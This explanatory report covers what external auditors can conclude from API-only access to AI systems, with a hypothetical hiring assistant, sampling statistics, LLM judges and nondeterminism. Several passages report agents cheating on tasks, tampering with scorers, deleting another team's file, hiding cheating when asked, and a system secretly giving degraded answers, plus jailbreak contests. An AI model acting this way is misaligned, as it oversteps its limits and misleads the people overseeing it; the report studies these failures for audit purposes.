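# What external auditors can and cannot conclude from API-only access to AI systems

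## What does an auditor see through an API?

An AI audit is a structured test of whether an AI system meets a stated requirement, such as treating job applicants alike or giving no help with building a weapon. Companies audit their own systems and sometimes give outsiders internal access, but many outside auditors, including academics, journalists and campaign groups, have only the access a paying customer has. They use an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send the system queries that the auditor chooses and receive its answers. Researchers call this API-only or black-box access.

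How much an auditor can conclude from API access depends on the system behind the API, which is rarely just a model. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that deployed systems usually combine several models with data pipelines and other infrastructure, and that a failure can come from any of these or from how they fit together.

A hiring assistant serves here as a hypothetical but ordinary example. A recruitment-software firm sells it to employers. The employer's program sends a job advertisement and a CV to an address on the firm's servers and gets back a recommendation (interview, hold or reject) with two sentences of explanation. The firm rents the underlying language model from a large AI developer through that developer's API. In this report, "endpoint" means the address and everything behind it, including the model,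 and "provider" means the company that runs the endpoint, in this case the recruitment-software firm. An auditor suspects that the assistant marks down older applicants. She has bought an account and can send as many made-up CVs as her budget allows.

### One query, start to finish

When the auditor sends a CV, the firm's software typically starts by adding a system prompt that she never sees, though providers arrange the steps in different orders. The prompt sets out the task, the employer's preferences and perhaps a scoring guide. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, describes system prompts as instructions that the model should follow whatever the user sends. One line in the prompt, such as "prefer recent qualifications", could produce the age effect on its own.

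The prompt then goes through an input filter. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the one on Azure, the cloud service where customers can rent OpenAI's models. A set of classifiers (models that sort text into categories) checks both the prompt and the reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A blocked prompt produces an error. A CV that describes ten years at a refuge for victims of domestic violence might conceivably trigger such a filter, and the applicant would then get no recommendation, for reasons unrelated to how the model judges CVs. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error note in the response's metadata.

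A router then decides which model gets the query. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, its report on the model and its safety tests, described a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation. Once a user reaches a usage limit, the router falls back on smaller versions. API customers could call the reasoning models directly. An audit of the routed system and an audit through the API could therefore both be labeled GPT-5 but test different systems.

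Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier blocks a request to one of its newer Claude models, the API can retry the request on another model, and that later turns of the same conversation may then go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Anthropic's support pages say that this switch is automatic in the company's apps but that API customers have to opt in.

The chosen model scores every possible next piece of text, a sampling step picks one, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. An output filter checks the reply and may withhold it or cut it short. The auditor receives the remaining text, "Hold. The candidate has relevant experience, but…", and any metadata the provider attaches.

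Providers can also intervene along this route without leaving a trace in the reply. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a case from June 2026, in which the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disclosed that if a classifier detected someone using the model to develop competing frontier models, the system would give them worse answers without telling them. The methods listed were changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and fine-tuning a small set of weights. After protests, Anthropic made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff."

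### Tokens, logits, logprobs and temperature

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the hiring assistant has just written "Recommendation:" and only three tokens are in serious contention, with logits of 2 for "interview", 1 for "hold" and 0 for "reject". The sampling software turns these into probabilities:

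p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum is over all tokens, and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the software draws the next token. A logprob is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities.

| Token | Logit | Logprob at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| interview | 2 | −0.41 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
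| hold | 1 | −1.41 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| reject | 0 | −2.41 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The same model with the same CV rejects the applicant 1.6% or 18.6% of the time, depending on the temperature, T. As T approaches zero, every draw returns "interview" and the auditor no longer sees any chance of rejection, though the logits have not changed. The probability of a rare output changes by a much larger factor. If a fourth token, perhaps the start of an insult, has a logit of −8, it comes up about once in 33,000 draws at T = 1 and about once in 300 at T = 2.

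If an AI screening assistant has a 9% chance of rejecting a CV, an auditor whose API returns logprobs can read that probability from a single reply. An auditor who sees only text has to send the same CV repeatedly and count the rejections, and a hundred tries might produce five or thirteen. However, each logprob holds only for the text that precedes it. If the assistant writes a paragraph of reasoning before its verdict, the 9% applies only to that particular paragraph, and another run would produce a different paragraph.

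The firm can shift these numbers too. OpenAI's reference page lists a setting, logit_bias, that adds a value between −100 and 100 to a token's logit before sampling. Adding 2 to "reject" would raise its probability at T = 1 from 9% to 42%. If the recruitment firm did this in its own code, the model's weights (its learned numbers) would be unchanged, and the auditor would see that the assistant was harsh but not why.

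Auditors are losing some of these controls. The same reference page still lists temperatures from 0 to 2 and logprobs for up to twenty candidate tokens, but support varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no logprobs. OpenRouter passes queries on to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting. An ignored setting is worse for an auditor than an error message, because she may report a temperature that never applied.

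Google, by contrast, offered logprobs for its Gemini models for a while. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced them as a way to see why a model chose one word over another, but they show only how close the alternatives were in probability, not why the model favored one. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user on Google's developer forum reported getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

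### One reply from many parts

The auditor receives a single reply from the whole system, including its input and output filters. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box access gives the auditor no way to study these filters separately from the rest of the system.

When an API has safeguards, an auditor may be unable to measure the model by itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two scores that the testing firm Vals AI calculated for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. Both scores are correct, but the first measures a filter with two models behind it and the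 second a filter with one, so neither is the score of Fable 5 by itself. Leaving out the blocked questions doesn't give that score either, because the filter determines which questions remain. The same problem affects Fable 5's result on Agents' Last Exam, a test made of long tasks, where it passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without switching to another model.

Some providers disclose when a request passes from one model to another. Anthropic's API reports which model produced a reply and lists each attempt, and Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), logs the switch. But a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model both arrive with the stop reason "refusal". *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) tells developers to check a separate category field to find out which classifier fired, but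 that field can be empty. The auditor of the hiring assistant is in a weaker position still, because she reaches the model through the recruitment firm's software, which need not pass on the details the model's developer sends to the firm.

### Four kinds of access

With API-only access, an auditor can only send queries and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as logprobs. White-box access gives her the model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a query) and lets her fine-tune the model (train it further). Outside-the-box access, a term from Casper and colleagues, covers the material around the system: training data, code, documents, logs, internal test results and the staff who can explain them.

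Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access. An auditor could read every bias test the recruitment firm ever ran without any access to the model, or have the weights without knowing what data the model was trained on. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers and campaign groups usually get black-box access, trusted third-party auditors get grey-box, regulators get grey-box or white-box, and internal teams get white-box.

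The boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access are not settled. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class fine-tuning on an auditor's own data as grey-box. They also count as black-box some privileges that ordinary customers don't have, such as switching off the safety classifiers or querying a version of the model that hasn't been trained against giving harmful answers. Two audits can therefore both be called black-box even if only one ran with the safety classifiers on. A public API that returns logprobs also gives grey-box access to any paying customer. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do and use the label at most as shorthand.

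### Five kinds of claim

Findings from an API differ in how much they assert, and the evidence has to grow with the assertion.

To show that a system did something at least once, an auditor needs only one reproducible example. If an assistant once described a 58-year-old as "too old for this team", that remains true however many courteous replies it also gives. The auditor keeps the exact query, settings, date and reply. Because sampling is random, reproducing the example may take several attempts.

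A claim about how often a system does something needs a count and a prompt population, the defined set of inputs from which the auditor draws her tests. "The assistant rejects 9% of applicants" is incomplete, but another person can check the claim that it rejected 45 of 500 invented CVs for nursing posts in the first week of December. The same system might reject CVs for accountants at a quite different rate.

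An auditor cannot show by sampling alone that a system never behaves a certain way, because some inputs will remain untested and even a tested input may occasionally produce a reply that the sample missed. A CV template with twenty yes-or-no details has 1,048,576 versions, and rewording its sentences would create more.

An auditor with API access can test whether something in the query causes a difference in the output. For example, she can change only the graduation year, send both versions many times and compare the recommendations. Causes inside the system are much harder to identify from queries. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial assistant that starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in its search store, instructions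 smuggled into a prompt, a model update or a weak check on transactions. The firm that deployed the assistant can check its logs, and the model's developer can test the training data. An outside regulator must infer the cause from the harmful outputs alone, with much lower confidence.

A matching model name is poor evidence that an auditor is testing the same system as before. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-handling bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The model that takes over Fable 5's blocked biology requests has also changed. It was Opus 4.8 in June 2026, and Anthropic has since described it as Opus 5. These changes were public. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) observes that many APIs return text without showing which model produced it, so an auditor would have to look for an unannounced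 change by comparing old replies with new ones.

### Endpoint, model and company

An API audit directly measures an endpoint. *KBF* (2026) presents a method for checking from an API's answers whether it is the one advertised. According to the paper, the method identifies the behavior of the served endpoint, including the effects of any document search or other tools it uses.

For the hiring assistant, an endpoint claim might be that between December 1 and 5, the address recommended an interview for 61% of CVs with a 2015 graduation date and 48% of the same CVs with a 1985 date. The auditor can support that claim from her own records. She can't conclude from them that the model is biased against older people, because the gap could come from the system prompt, a filter or an adjusted logit. If the firm discloses which model it rents, she can rent the same one and send it the same CVs without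 the firm's additions. If the gap disappears, the firm's part of the chain is the more likely source. If it persists, the developer's part is more likely, though she is still testing an endpoint that includes the developer's own filters.

Claims about a company go further still, for example that it knew about the gap, tuned the assistant on past hiring decisions, or never tested for age. Replies to queries may prompt such questions, but the answers are in records and in what staff know. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic disclosed the plan to degrade answers in its own system card. Forethought adds that the plan plausibly contradicted Claude's published constitution, which sets out how Anthropic trains the model to behave. Under the constitution, Claude should be open about any way its help falls short of its best. An auditor who knew everything about the model's training could have concluded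 that the model does not secretly underperform, and still have been wrong about the endpoint.

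## How often does the system fail, and how sure can the auditor be?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tries, and both depend on choices the auditor makes before she sends any queries. Suppose the auditor of the hiring assistant wants to know how often an applicant's age counts against them in its explanations.

She starts by writing down what counts as a failure. "Mentions age unfavorably" is too loose, because two readers could disagree about a word like "overqualified". A tighter rule is that a reply fails if it gives the applicant's age or the length of their career as a reason for caution. The rule also has to cover CVs that get no reply. She can count blocked CVs separately, but if she drops them without saying so, she changes the rate, just as the treatment of blocked questions changed Fable 5's science score. She settles all this before reading any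 replies, because otherwise she might choose the rule that gives the more striking number.

Then she defines the prompt population as made-up CVs for forty occupations, which a script assembles by picking a graduation year, a work history and a writing style at random. The script draws 3,000 CVs. If she chose CVs by hand because they looked likely to make the assistant fail, she would find failures sooner, but her count wouldn't estimate the failure rate in any population. She sends each CV once, in a fresh conversation.

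She grades the replies and finds 30 failures, a rate of 1.0%. Another 3,000 CVs from the same script might have given 24 failures or 37, so she reports an interval as well. A common choice for small rates is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.01 and n = 3,000, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.4%. If many auditors repeated the whole exercise, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate for this population.

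Estimating a failure rate precisely requires many prompts. Three failures in 300 prompts is a rate of 1.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 2.9%. With 300 failures in 30,000 prompts, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 0.9% and 1.1%. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many prompts.

### When nothing fails

What if all 3,000 replies pass? If the true failure rate is p, one reply passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent replies all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the highest p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

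(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 3,000 clean replies it gives an upper bound of 0.1%, with 95% confidence. (The Wilson formula gives 0.13%, because it splits the 5% between the two ends of the interval.)

With a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, ten million conversations like the tested ones could still include 10,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million replies without a failure. A test with no failures therefore supports only an upper bound on the rate, and halving that bound takes twice as many failure-free replies.

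### Errors in grading

Reading 3,000 replies takes a person days, so auditors often give the job to another language model, called an LLM judge. Judges make mistakes in both directions. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound replies that it passes. The rate of flags mixes the two:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

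Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 54 of the 3,000 replies, or 1.8%. The corrected failure rate is 0.008/0.89, or about 0.9%, half the flagged rate. That means there were about 27 real failures, and the judge caught 24 of them. The other 30 flags were false alarms, 1% of the 2,973 sound replies. If 5% of replies were failures, 83% of the same judge's flags would be right. Here only 45% are, because there are far more sound replies for each failure.

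The correction is very sensitive to specificity when failures are rare. Holding sensitivity at 90% and the flags at 54:

| Judge's specificity | Corrected failure rate | Real failures among 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 98.2% | 0.0% | 0 |
| 98.5% | 0.3% | 10 |
| 99.0% | 0.9% | 27 |
| 99.5% | 1.5% | 44 |
| 100% | 2.0% | 60 |

The auditor has to estimate specificity from a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the judge have graded. If the judge wrongly flags 5 of 500 sound replies, its false-alarm rate is 1%, with a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 2.3%. The upper end is above 1.8%, so she cannot rule out that all 54 flags were false alarms. This is why *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) pairs the correction with confidence intervals that include uncertainty from both the test set and the calibration set. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*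 (2026) also combines a few human labels with many cheap judge labels, but it estimates the failure rate by constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the rate that best fits both sets of labels within stated limits.

Some audits only need to decide whether a failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit of α into a flag rate of FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, where TPR is the judge's sensitivity and FPR its false-alarm rate. For the judge above, a 1% limit becomes a flag rate of 1.89%, or about 57 flags in 3,000. The judge flagged the assistant 54 times. That is under the limit by about three flags, but chance alone could produce a much larger gap, so the auditor shouldn't certify that the assistant passed.

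With only 54 flags, a simpler option is to read them all. Suppose she confirms 24 as failures and rules out the other 30 as false alarms. To check for failures the judge missed, she reads 500 of the unflagged replies at random and finds none. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the 2,946 unflagged replies could be failures, which is about 18. The sample therefore holds between 24 and about 42 failures, or 0.8% to 1.4%, before she adds the sampling error from drawing only 3,000 CVs.

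A judge's error rates also depend on what it can read. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on the records of AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. When an agent had used the wrong tool, a judge that saw only the outcome detected the error 34% of the time, while two judges that read through the steps detected it every time. An auditor whose API returns only the final answer has only the weaker kind of evidence. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another, so the auditor also can't rely on the calibration from someone else's audit. The paper proposes having people check a random sample of the judge's decisions, drawn with known probabilities, and reporting a range of possible answers where the calibration doesn't cover the system under test. This protocol has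 not yet been tested on real agent evaluations with live judges.

Sometimes the auditor can avoid judges by choosing a failure that a program can recognize. The hiring assistant's verdict is one of three words, so a script can count rejections without error. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies this idea to reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent. It plants detectable loopholes in a set of coding tasks, so the environment registers when an agent uses one. Such a test measures only the use of loopholes its designer thought to plant.

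### Related prompts and many comparisons

All the intervals so far assume that the prompts are independent. Test sets often aren't built that way. An auditor short of time might write 60 CVs and make 50 small variations of each. If the assistant stumbles on one version it will probably stumble on its siblings, and the 3,000 prompts then carry less information than 3,000 separate ones. A standard approximation divides the sample size by

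1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group go together, from 0 to 1. With m = 50 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9 and the 3,000 prompts are worth about 508. The interval around 1.0% widens from 0.7–1.4% to about 0.4–2.3%. Writing more CVs helps far more than making more variations. Sending one CV fifty times is the extreme case, since it reveals the chance of failure for that CV and very little about others.

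Breaking the results down by occupation can also make chance differences look real. Suppose the 3,000 CVs include 75 for each of 40 occupations, and the assistant fails on exactly 1% of CVs in every occupation. Any given occupation has about a 4% chance of showing three or more failures, which would look like a failure rate of at least 4%. Across 40 occupations, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will do so. If that occupation is nursing, an auditor who reports that the assistant is four times worse for nurses is mistaking chance for a real difference. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. In this example, an occupation would then need five failures in 75 to be statistically significant. The auditor can also treat nursing as a lead and test it again with new CVs, which is often more convincing to readers who dislike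 statistics.

Checking the results after every hundred prompts and stopping once they look damning has a similar effect, because each check is another chance for a fluke. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends using confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the auditor checks the results. It also recommends that league tables give each system a set of plausible ranks instead of a single place.

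### Failure rates from 2026

Several groups published failure rates for AI agents in 2026, and the numbers are easier to interpret with these problems in mind.

The AI safety firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

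Gray Swan doesn't state on the tracker's home page what access it had to the models, but this kind of test needs only an API because the agent acts inside an environment that the tester runs and can inspect. Faisal says the firm pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as one from 150 independent runs. Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, which is also uncertain, so an auditor can't be sure which of the two has the lower rate. The gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance. Each score is a plain average over 25 scenarios, so a score of 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which the agent cheated a fifth of the time. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't judge for themselves what population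 the 25 scenarios represent.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system while following set rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives the counts for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%. If the runs were independent, the Wilson interval would be 11.3% to 17.5% for GPT-5.4 and 8.8% to 14.5% for GPT-5.5. These intervals overlap considerably, so GPT-5.4's 13 extra cases over GPT-5.5 are not enough to support a headline naming it the worst of the three. The evidence for a difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is stronger.

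AISI used an LLM judge to find the cheating and described the resulting rates as lower bounds. It estimated how much cheating the judge missed by running it on examples that people had identified by hand. The judge read the models' reasoning as well as their actions, but many APIs do not return that reasoning. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the judge may have been less sensitive for those two. Asking the models could not replace the judge, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and said it was wrong less than half the time.

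Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, shows most clearly how much a rate can depend on definitions and methods. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), written for the security firm Dreadnode, lists earlier findings of cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs, then reports 37.1%. The 0.3% came from NIST, the US standards agency, and covers all logs, while the 37.1% covers only successful runs. Models succeeded in 41.5% of runs, so the 37.1% amounts to about 15% of all runs, which is still fifty times NIST's figure. Different models and detection methods probably explain much of that gap. NIST warned that its tool could miss cases and that its figures show what the tool detected, not how the models behave in any absolute sense.

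Kouremetis also varied the instructions, running 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts and auditing each of the 1,518 runs individually. His measure of cheating, "cheat propensity," fell from 33.0% under the ordinary prompt to 8.5% under the strictest one, which listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure. The wording of the instructions is therefore part of the prompt population, and a rate quoted without it is hard to use. The totals imply one run per model, task and prompt, so each model's rate under a given prompt rests on 23 runs. One model never cheated under the ordinary prompt, but zero in 23 is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions, but with 22 models compared, some of those increases may be due to chance.

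### From test prompts to users

A narrow interval around a well-graded rate still describes the test prompts. The rate among users depends on what users send:

rate among users = Σ (share of use of type i × failure rate for type i)

Imagine that the hiring assistant fails on 0.2% of CVs from people under 50 and 1.8% of CVs from people over 50. The auditor's script produces equal numbers of each, so she correctly measures 1.0% for her test set. If only a tenth of real applicants are over 50, the correct rate among applicants is 0.36%. At a firm that recruits retired engineers as consultants, the correct rate could be close to 1.8%.

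To estimate how often the assistant fails in real use from her test results, the auditor needs to know how it is used. If she knew what share of real CVs belonged to each type, she could reweight her results. A random sample of real requests would be better because it would include cases her script never produces, such as scanned CVs with garbled text, applications in Portuguese, or employers who paste in their own instructions. She would also need the total number of requests and the settings and system prompts that different employers use. The provider has all of this information, but the API doesn't return it. Even a perfect sample would go out of date as the customers changed.

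Public reports can't establish how often a system fails. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about misbehaving AI agents from public posts. An LLM classifier sorted 217 of them (6.0% of the complaints) under reward hacking. Nobody knows how many times people used agents without complaining, or how many failures went unnoticed, so the collection can show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. The site labels the incidents as reports, not verified events.

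Tests with hostile users can collect many attempts, but the participants are not typical users. In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of 26 models. They succeeded in 157,308 of 5.7 million messages (2.8%), and 1,179 of the participants (26%) succeeded at least once. All the participants were trying to get harmful replies and adjusted their attacks as they went, so neither figure is the chance that an ordinary user gets one. The 2.8% is also less precise than a rate from 5.7 million independent messages would be, because messages from the same attacker are related.

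### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three treats every passing reply alike, though some may have come much closer to failing than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that prompt shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt with a chance of 1 in 1,000 will almost always pass a single try, but it is a sign that a larger batch of prompts may contain one with a higher chance.

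The method ranks the test prompts by elicitation probability and tracks how the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻³ and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻². The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. If it keeps shrinking by a third for each tenfold increase, the top 1 in 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−1.33, or 4.6%, and the top 1 in 100,000 will have 10^−0.89, or 13%. An auditor who tested 1,000 prompts would therefore predict that a deployment with 100,000 will include at least one prompt on which the system fails about one time in eight.

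Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher than each. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It holds if the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, one of three shapes the theory allows.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, a factor of about 250, for a simpler method that fits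 a bell curve to all the scores. The new method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the simpler method's in 72%. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is. A fiftyfold error can still be useful because these probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, and a pass-or-fail test of the same prompts would have found nothing.

They also forecast the chance of at least one bad reply when every prompt is tried once. This chance can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to get a bad reply. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 prompts that each get a bad reply once in 100,000 tries. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 test prompts had an average error of 1.3 on the same scale, a factor of 20.

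An API auditor may have trouble getting the elicitation probabilities, because most of the experiments computed them from logprobs, which newer endpoints such as GPT-6 Astra don't return. The experiments used the logprobs to calculate the probability of one specific harmful answer or of a telltale keyword in it. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller version on Claude 3.5 Haiku that needs only text. They sampled each of 10,000 prompts at least 100 times, for a total of at least a million replies, and counted how many contained the keyword. In 75% of cases, those forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would fail more than half the time. An auditor who wanted only the forecast, and not the large batch to check it against, would need a tenth as many queries or fewer, but that is still a lot to buy.

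The method also assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same population. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that users may take it into new settings. They suggest that a model's developer could draw test prompts from past usage. The auditor of the hiring assistant has only her script, so she would be forecasting the worst case among ten million made-up CVs. Going from 3,000 CVs to ten million conversations is also an increase of about 3,300 times, while the largest forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test.

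## What does it matter that the same query gets different answers?

So far the auditor has sent each CV once. If she sends one again, the answer may be "hold" instead of "interview", even though neither the CV nor the assistant has changed. Researchers call this nondeterminism. Some of it is deliberate and comes from the temperature setting. The rest is a side effect of how computers add numbers, and it persists at temperature 0, where the software always takes the token with the highest logit.

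### Rounding and server load

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so a sum depends on the order of its terms. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but each logit comes from a very large number of additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers, which should sum to zero, in 10,000 random orders.

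The order of the additions changes because servers process many customers' requests together in batches. To keep the chip's cores busy, the software may split its sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the auditor can neither see nor control. The same batch of requests would get the same answers every time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that the unpredictable order in which cores finish, a common explanation for the variation, plays no part when a language model writes a reply.

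A rounding difference usually has no visible effect, because the top token leads by a wide margin. But if "interview" has a logit of 2.000 and "hold" has 1.999, a tiny error can reverse their order. The model then writes its explanation to follow "hold", and the two replies have little in common after that.

Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, and got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Later near-ties between possible next tokens split the replies further. When the engineers rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

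That fix slows the model down. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the new calculations. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the same work, for SGLang, a free program for running language models. An API auditor benefits only if the provider chooses to run such a mode.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much rounding changes token probabilities. They ran four fairly small open-weight models on four types of chip, 50 times per configuration, alongside varying numbers of unrelated questions. Among the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points across the runs, and only about 1% moved by as much as 5 points. The larger changes occurred in probabilities between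 roughly 20% and 80%. Rounding disturbs all logits about equally, but the formula that turns logits into probabilities is most sensitive for mid-range probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 0.1 takes it from 50% to 52.5%, or from 1% to 1.1%.

Larger batches increased the variation, while the type of chip and the size of the model made little difference. Each model ran on a single chip, which Fu and colleagues consider the best case for repeatability. Large commercial models run on many chips, so their outputs may vary more.

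A logprob is itself a slightly noisy measurement when the verdict is uncertain. Where an API still returns logprobs, the auditor can use them to see from a single reply where the near-ties are.

### Repeatability at temperature 0

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chipmaker Qualcomm, used Anthropic's commercial API to send two Claude models 20 ordinary prompts, ten times each at temperature 0. The prompts ranged from asking for the capital of France to requesting a haiku about the ocean. The exact-match rate, or how often the replies to a prompt were identical, was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Twenty prompts are too few to predict how consistent either model would be on other tasks, but the results show that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies.

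Longer replies have more places to diverge. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026)

 asked three models for exercise plans at temperature 0, with 20 requests for each patient scenario. GPT-4.1 produced 120 different texts in 120 replies, Sonnet 4.6 produced 84, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33. Yet in the clinical scenarios, GPT-4.1 recommended low-intensity resistance exercise 98.8% of the time. Gemini repeated itself far more, but *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* could not classify the intensity in 32.5% of its clinical replies. Identical wording is therefore a poor test of whether a system's decisions are stable. The auditor of the hiring assistant should measure variation in the verdict, since her claims are about verdicts.

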